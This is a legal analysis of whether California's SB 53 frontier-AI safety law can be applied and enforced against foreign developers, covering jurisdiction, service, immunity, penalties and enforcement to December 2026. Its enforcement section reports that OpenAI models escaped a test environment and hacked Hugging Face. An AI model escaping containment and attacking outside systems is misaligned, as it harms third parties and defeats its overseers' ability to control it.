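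According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July federal bill keeps SB 53's compute threshold but would define a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, counting affiliates and looking back 36 months. Worldwide revenue would therefore matter much less in deciding which foreign companies owe the heavier duties. A laboratory with $60 million in sales and $1.5 billion in AI spending would be large under the federal bill but not under SB 53. SB 53 would treat an online retailer with $50 billion in sales as large if it had trained a frontier model, but the federal bill would not if the retailer had spent only $400 million on AI.

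The bill would also add a territorial element that SB 53 lacks. It defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. In federal statutes, foreign commerce usually means trade between the United States and other countries. A French company that sells to Americans would fit this definition, while a Chinese company that sells only in China probably would not. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not make a statute apply abroad, so the phrase would leave some of SB 53's uncertainty in place.

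A company that the federal law doesn't cover might escape California's too. The summary describes a ban on states placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. The ban does not appear to be limited to developers that the federal law covers. It also appears to reach existing laws, despite the word "new", because the summary names SB 53 as one of the clause's targets.

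California would keep a role under the federal bill, because a state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' reports and enforce the federal duties. Penalties would run up to $1 million per violation for each day, while SB 53's cap does not mention days. California's attorney general, who also enforces SB 53, could therefore sue a foreign developer for a larger penalty under a federal statute that raises no dormant Commerce Clause problem.

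These details may change. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November 2026 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Senators have been working on a different plan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would require AI companies to take reasonable care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. None of these proposals has become law.

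SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent federal law pre-empts it. The Constitution would require that result anyway, but the provision makes it easier for a court to set aside one duty and keep the others. If Congress took over incident reporting alone, for example, a foreign developer could still be subject to California's framework requirement. The act also lets the state allow developers to follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own, if the federal standard is at least as strict.

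## Could California enforce the duties against a foreign developer? Briskin v. Shopify and the record so far

Congress has not preempted SB 53, so a foreign developer that must publish a frontier AI framework and doesn't is violating California law. To penalise the company, the Attorney General would have to sue in a court with jurisdiction over it, serve it, win a judgment and collect the money. A hypothetical example is a Chinese developer with $2 billion in annual revenue that sells a frontier model to Californians online, has no American office and has published no framework.

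The Attorney General's office would first have to notice a violation. SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. These are likely to reveal less about a laboratory in Hangzhou than about one in San Francisco. The state would also have to prove that the company used more than 10^26 operations, and an entry on New York's public list would be useful evidence of that.

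### Daimler and foreign parents

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant. A California court may lack that power over a company even when a statute applies to it. The law firm Reed Smith describes two kinds of personal jurisdiction. General jurisdiction lets a court hear any claim against a company with close enough ties to the state, while specific jurisdiction depends on how the defendant, the state and the lawsuit are connected.

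*Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014) nearly rules out general jurisdiction over foreign developers. Argentine residents sued the German carmaker in California over its Argentine subsidiary's alleged part in kidnappings and killings during Argentina's military dictatorship. For jurisdiction, they relied on the California offices and large car sales of another subsidiary, Mercedes-Benz USA. The US Supreme Court held that a company is normally "at home" only where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of business. It found the American subsidiary's California contacts insufficient for general jurisdiction, even if they counted as Daimler's own.

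Mercedes-Benz USA's sales in California were 2.4 percent of Daimler's worldwide sales. Justice Ginsburg explained that courts must compare a company's business in the state with its business everywhere else. Worldwide revenue therefore helps the state show that a company is a large frontier developer, but it also makes the company's California business look small.

California courts have general jurisdiction over Alphabet and Google, but not over Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. A subsidiary or research office in Palo Alto would not change that, so the Attorney General would need specific jurisdiction over those three.

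### Briskin and online business

*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) makes specific jurisdiction easier to establish over companies that deal with Californians online. Brandon Briskin used an iPhone in California to buy clothing from a California shop, and Shopify, a Canadian company, processed the payment. Briskin alleged that Shopify put tracking software on his phone, collected his personal data without permission and used it to build a profile of him for merchants.

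A federal trial court and a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit both found no jurisdiction over Shopify. A larger Ninth Circuit panel then reheard the case and asked whether Shopify had expressly aimed its conduct at California, whether the claims arose out of that conduct, and whether it was fair to make Shopify defend itself there. Bloomberg Law reports that the court's answer to each question was "a very clear 'yes.'"

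Shopify argued that it treated California like everywhere else. Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had accepted that argument, requiring an online company to single out the state. The court overruled them because that requirement would let a company do business in every state and escape specific jurisdiction in all of them. It found that Shopify had expressly aimed its conduct at California through its "extraction, maintenance, and commercial distribution" of Californians' data (opinion quoted by Dechert, another law firm).

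A developer that sells a chatbot worldwide could therefore no longer contest jurisdiction by showing that it does not single out Californians. Like Shopify, it takes their money and data, and it can usually tell where they are. Sheppard Mullin's *Ninth Circuit En Banc Reverses Panel Decision* stresses that the court upheld jurisdiction over a Canadian company solely because of how it handled consumers' data.

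Some lawyers think the court went too far, as the title *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025) makes clear. *Ninth Circuit Privacy Ruling Could Be Used to Expand Potential Forums* (2025) calls the decision an "outlier" and predicts that it will matter most in privacy cases.

The decision also does not bind California's courts, where the Attorney General would probably sue. A foreign developer could seldom move the case to federal court, because federal jurisdiction over disputes between citizens of different states or countries does not cover suits brought by a state. State judges would treat *Briskin* as persuasive and look first to decisions of the US and California Supreme Courts.

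### Is a missing framework related to sales in California?

Specific jurisdiction over a company that sells in California also requires that the lawsuit "arise out of or relate to" the company's contacts with the state. Two US Supreme Court decisions show how much this requirement can matter.

In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the drug company had sold almost 187 million Plavix pills in California. The Court still held that people from other states who had taken the drug elsewhere could not sue the company in California, because their claims had nothing to do with those sales. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), residents of Montana and Minnesota sued over accidents in their home states. Ford had originally sold the two cars elsewhere, but it had advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states. The Court held that this activity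 was related closely enough to the claims for the suits to proceed there.

The state has a good argument under *Ford* if Californians use the developer's frontier model, because the missing framework should have described the risks of the model the company sells in California. The developer would answer that its customers did not cause the omission, and that it would owe the same document even if it had never sold anything in the state. *Briskin* would not settle the dispute, since that lawsuit was about the data collection itself.

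The state's argument is weaker if the developer sells Californians only a smaller model and keeps its frontier model in China, because the claim then concerns a product that nobody in California can buy. A court could still find that the framework relates to the company's California business, but *Bristol-Myers* would be a serious obstacle.

This creates a problem for the state if it argues that SB 53 applies without any link to California. If the duty does not depend on sales in the state, the developer can more easily argue that a lawsuit over the duty does not relate to those sales. If a court instead reads the act as requiring a link, sales to Californians help create the duty, and it is much easier for the state to show that the lawsuit relates to them. The Attorney General would therefore have a practical reason to argue for the narrower reading.

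Even if the claim relates to California, a court must consider whether it is fair to make the company defend itself there. In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), the US Supreme Court refused to let a California court decide a dispute between a Taiwanese and a Japanese company, partly because the state had little interest in it. California would have a much stronger interest in enforcing its own safety law.

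### Do open-weight downloads suffice?

A developer that only publishes model weights has a better defence. In *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002), the organisation that licensed DVD encryption sued a student in Indiana, in a California court, for helping to post a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The California Supreme Court found, by four votes to three, that California had no jurisdiction over the student. The website only offered information, and there was no evidence that anyone in California had ever downloaded the program from it.

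Snell & Wilmer's *Ninth Circuit Substantially Expands Personal Jurisdiction Over E-Commerce Businesses* (2025) notes that courts historically declined jurisdiction over passive websites. Posting weights for anyone to download is similar to running such a website. *Briskin* weakens that tradition, but in that case Shopify took data from a phone it allegedly knew was in California. A developer that puts its weights on another company's website may receive no data and not know who downloaded them.

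Some differences favour the state. Evidence of Californian downloads would be easy to find for a popular model, and the developer may want Californian companies to build products on it. But free downloads alone are probably not enough. Paid access to the same model, support contracts with Californian businesses or user accounts registered in the state would make the state's case much stronger.

A developer of this kind could owe duties under SB 53 because Californians use its model, even if California's courts lack personal jurisdiction over it.

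### Indiana's suit against TikTok

In 2022, Indiana's Attorney General sued TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The state alleged that TikTok had misled users about how much mature content its app contained and whether the Chinese government could obtain their data. A trial judge dismissed the claims in 2023, partly for lack of personal jurisdiction.

In *State v. TikTok Inc.* (2024), the Indiana Court of Appeals reversed that decision. It held that Indiana had specific jurisdiction over claims about an app that TikTok provided to people in the state, and that free use of the app could be a consumer transaction because users gave TikTok their data in return. This resembles a free chatbot that collects users' prompts, but not a free download of weights, which may give the developer no data.

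The decision would help California most if a developer had made false statements about safety to its users. Indiana's case was about what TikTok told people in Indiana, whereas failing to publish a framework involves no statement to anyone. TikTok also had an American operating company that Indiana could sue without sending papers to China.

### Serving the papers abroad

The Attorney General would have to formally notify the Chinese developer of the lawsuit. The United States and China both belong to the Hague Service Convention of 1965, which governs how litigants send court papers abroad. China does not allow foreign litigants to deliver them by post. California would have to translate the complaint into Chinese and send it to the Ministry of Justice in Beijing, which would arrange for a local court to deliver it. The process can take many months.

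China could refuse the request. The convention covers only "civil or commercial matters", and a government might argue that a penalty sought by another government is neither civil nor commercial. A country can also reject a request that would infringe its sovereignty or security. If California received no reply for six months despite reasonable efforts to get one, the convention would allow its court to enter a default judgment, a judgment against a defendant that has not responded.

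Serving a developer in France is easier because France accepts service by post. California can avoid the convention altogether if the developer has a suitable representative in the United States. In *Volkswagenwerk AG v. Schlunk* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed a plaintiff to serve a German parent by delivering the papers to its American subsidiary, because Illinois law treated the subsidiary as the parent's agent. A California appeals court reached a similar result for a Japanese manufacturer in *Yamaha Motor Co. v. Superior Court* (2009). A local subsidiary can therefore make its parent much easier to serve, even though it does not make the parent "at home" in California.

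### Developers that belong to a government

A state-owned developer may also be immune. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign governments and their agencies from most lawsuits in American courts. It also protects companies if a government directly owns most of their shares. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that ownership through another company does not count.

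State investors' small stake in DeepSeek would not give the company sovereign immunity. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute probably would have immunity because it is part of the government.

The main exception is for commercial activity. If the institute sold access to a frontier model in California, the state would argue that the institute was acting like any other business. But the lawsuit must be "based upon" the commercial activity. In *OBB Personenverkehr AG v. Sachs* (2015), a Californian who had bought a rail pass from an American travel agent lost both legs in an accident at an Austrian station. The US Supreme Court held that the lawsuit was based on the accident in Austria, not the sale. The institute could similarly argue that a lawsuit over a missing framework is based on what its managers failed to do in Abu Dhabi.

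### How large could the penalty be?

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that amount in about 17 and a half hours. Alibaba, at its recent rate, takes in $1 million in a little over three minutes.

The number of violations therefore matters more than the maximum penalty for each one. The table assumes that the Chinese developer has gone two years without a framework, released three models without transparency reports and failed to send summaries of eight internal-use assessments to the state.

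| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty | Share of one year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the failures as one violation | 1 | $1 million | 0.05 percent |
| Each missing document | 12 | $12 million | 0.6 percent |
| As above, but a new violation each day for the framework | 741 | $741 million | 37 percent |

Counting violations by document fits the wording best. The act penalises a developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", in the singular (California Legislature). Daily counting has less support, because the Legislature specifies daily penalties when it wants them. California's Water Code, for example, sets some penalties "for each day" of a violation. A penalty of $741 million for missing documents would also invite a challenge under the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

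A court could count false statements differently. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under laws that capped penalties at $2,500 per violation. The trial court had counted the company's individual misleading communications. If a court used that method for a false safety claim under SB 53, the penalties could add up quickly.

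The Attorney General could also use the Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws and was the statute at issue in *Sullivan*. Its penalties are only $2,500 per violation, but courts can use it to order a company to change its conduct, and SB 53's penalty section mentions no such orders. It may also let the state act against smaller frontier developers. After *Sullivan*, however, the state would have trouble using it against conduct abroad.

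### Collecting the money

A Chinese or French court would probably not help California collect an SB 53 penalty. Courts in most countries refuse to enforce another government's penalties. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court drew the main distinction between laws that punish a public wrong and laws that compensate a private person. SB 53's penalty goes to the state and does not compensate any private person.

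Chinese courts sometimes enforce American judgments in private disputes. In 2017, a court in Wuhan enforced a Los Angeles court's judgment about a share sale. But a penalty is not a private dispute, and California would have little basis to object if China refused to enforce one, because California's own statute on foreign money judgments also excludes fines and penalties.

Even another American state might refuse to enforce a California penalty judgment. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance Co.* (1888), Wisconsin had won penalties in its own courts against a Louisiana insurer that failed to file a required annual statement, but the US Supreme Court refused to help it collect them. Later decisions require states to enforce one another's tax judgments but have not clearly settled whether they must enforce penalty judgments.

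California would therefore look for property in the state. It could try to seize money in Californian bank accounts, payments owed by Californian customers, or money that Apple and Google, both headquartered in California, collect for the developer when they sell its apps. If the developer had a Californian subsidiary, the state could pursue the parent's shares in it, although the subsidiary's own property would normally be safe. Alibaba's listing on the New York Stock Exchange would not help California much, because the shares that trade there belong to investors.

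A developer that gives its weights away and has no Californian customers may have nothing to seize. It could ignore the lawsuit and let the court enter a default judgment. The judgment would put future Californian revenue at risk and might worry business customers, but that would matter little to a company with no plans to sell in California.

### When a foreign government forbids the disclosure

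A developer willing to comply with SB 53 might be punished at home for doing so. Foreign law is not a ground for redaction, but some Chinese secrecy rules would cause few problems because another ground for redaction would often apply.

| Information that China might want to keep secret | Ground for redaction under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| How the developer protects its model weights | The developer's cybersecurity |
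| Details of a test for biological weapons knowledge | Public safety |
| An unpublished training method | Trade secrets |
| A secret Chinese government laboratory's role in testing the model | No obvious ground |

The last row could cause a conflict, because a large frontier developer's transparency report must summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. If the laboratory's role were a state secret, the developer could not disclose it without breaking Chinese law. It could try to redact the information on public safety grounds, but the act mentions national security only in connection with the United States. It would also have to describe and justify the redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allowed, and keep the full text for five years.

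Chinese export rules are less likely to conflict with the act. China has restricted exports of some AI technology since 2020, but a summary of safety practices seldom contains enough detail to transfer a technology. If it did, the developer could usually redact that detail as a trade secret.

Another limit on the redaction rule, which could matter more to a Chinese company, is that it applies only when a developer "publishes documents". The act provides no redaction rule for the incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks that developers send privately to California's Office of Emergency Services. It exempts both from public records requests but allows the state to pass incident reports to the federal government. A Chinese developer could therefore have to report a serious security failure to a California agency, knowing that the federal government might receive the report.

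China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The law may not cover a routine report to the Office of Emergency Services, which is mainly an emergency agency, but it would more clearly cover documents that the Attorney General demanded for an investigation or trial. Violations can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $750,000) and an order to suspend business, which would be a far greater threat than one SB 53 penalty.

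American courts don't treat a foreign ban on disclosure as an automatic excuse. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law against supplying evidence for foreign lawsuits did not prevent an American court from ordering a party to produce that evidence. But in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Court reversed the dismissal of a Swiss company's lawsuit because Swiss law had stopped the company from producing bank records and it had tried in good faith to get permission. SB 53's penalties depend on the severity of the violation, so a developer that had asked Beijing for permission and published everything else could expect a small penalty.

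### Which foreign developers have published frameworks?

Several foreign companies published safety frameworks before SB 53 existed, so the original versions could not have cited it. Most did so because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Naver of South Korea published its framework in June 2024, and Cohere of Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates followed in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework just before the summit.

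Naver, with billions of dollars in revenue, easily passes that test, but it is not known to have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its framework is better evidence of international pressure than of California's influence.

Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments, but did not publish a framework by the February 2025 deadline. It later signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires companies with the most capable models to send a framework to the EU's AI Office, and to publish a summary only if necessary to deal with the risks. Mistral could therefore satisfy the code, but not SB 53, with an unpublished framework.

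In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek and more than a dozen other companies signed joint safety commitments in December 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangers, but the joint pledge does not set out how each company decides whether its model is too dangerous to release. No Chinese company was on the European Commission's first list of signatories to the code of practice in August 2025.

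As of early December 2026, there is no public report that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Mistral has written a framework for SB 53. This does not show that any of them is violating the act, because the three Chinese companies' known models are probably below the compute threshold and Mistral had too little revenue in 2025 to owe one this year.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

California has brought no publicly reported action under SB 53 against any developer, foreign or American. It has focused on companies in San Francisco.

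A watchdog group made the first public accusation in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI had violated the act by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported that the case could become the first test of the law and expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The September 2025 amendments help explain why. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the changes narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". If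 a Chinese company's model hacked a Californian business without injuring anyone, the developer might also not have to report it.

OpenAI then asked California to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would give foreign developers an added duty before they have released anything, when California's courts are least likely to have jurisdiction over them.

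Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) said the office was still monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws. Cheng (2026) reported the same day in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. The office has made no reported statement on whether SB 53 covers foreign developers.

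Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*). The state is suing for public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). It wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither Barmann nor Boone mentions a claim under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

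The lawsuit suggests that the Attorney General may prefer older, broader laws even when the defendant is a frontier developer. Those laws could work better against a foreign company whose model had caused damage in California, because the claim would concern harm in the state rather than a document missing from a foreign website. But OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the case will not test jurisdiction over a foreign company, service abroad or collection from a company with few American assets.

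In December 2026, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow the development of AI and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The Legislature could require foreign developers to appoint an agent in California to accept court papers. It might also require them to accept the jurisdiction of California's courts as a condition of doing business there. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a similar Pennsylvania law 5–4, but Justice Alito, whose vote was necessary for the result, suggested that such laws might violate the dormant Commerce Clause. The condition also would not bind a developer that does no business in the state.
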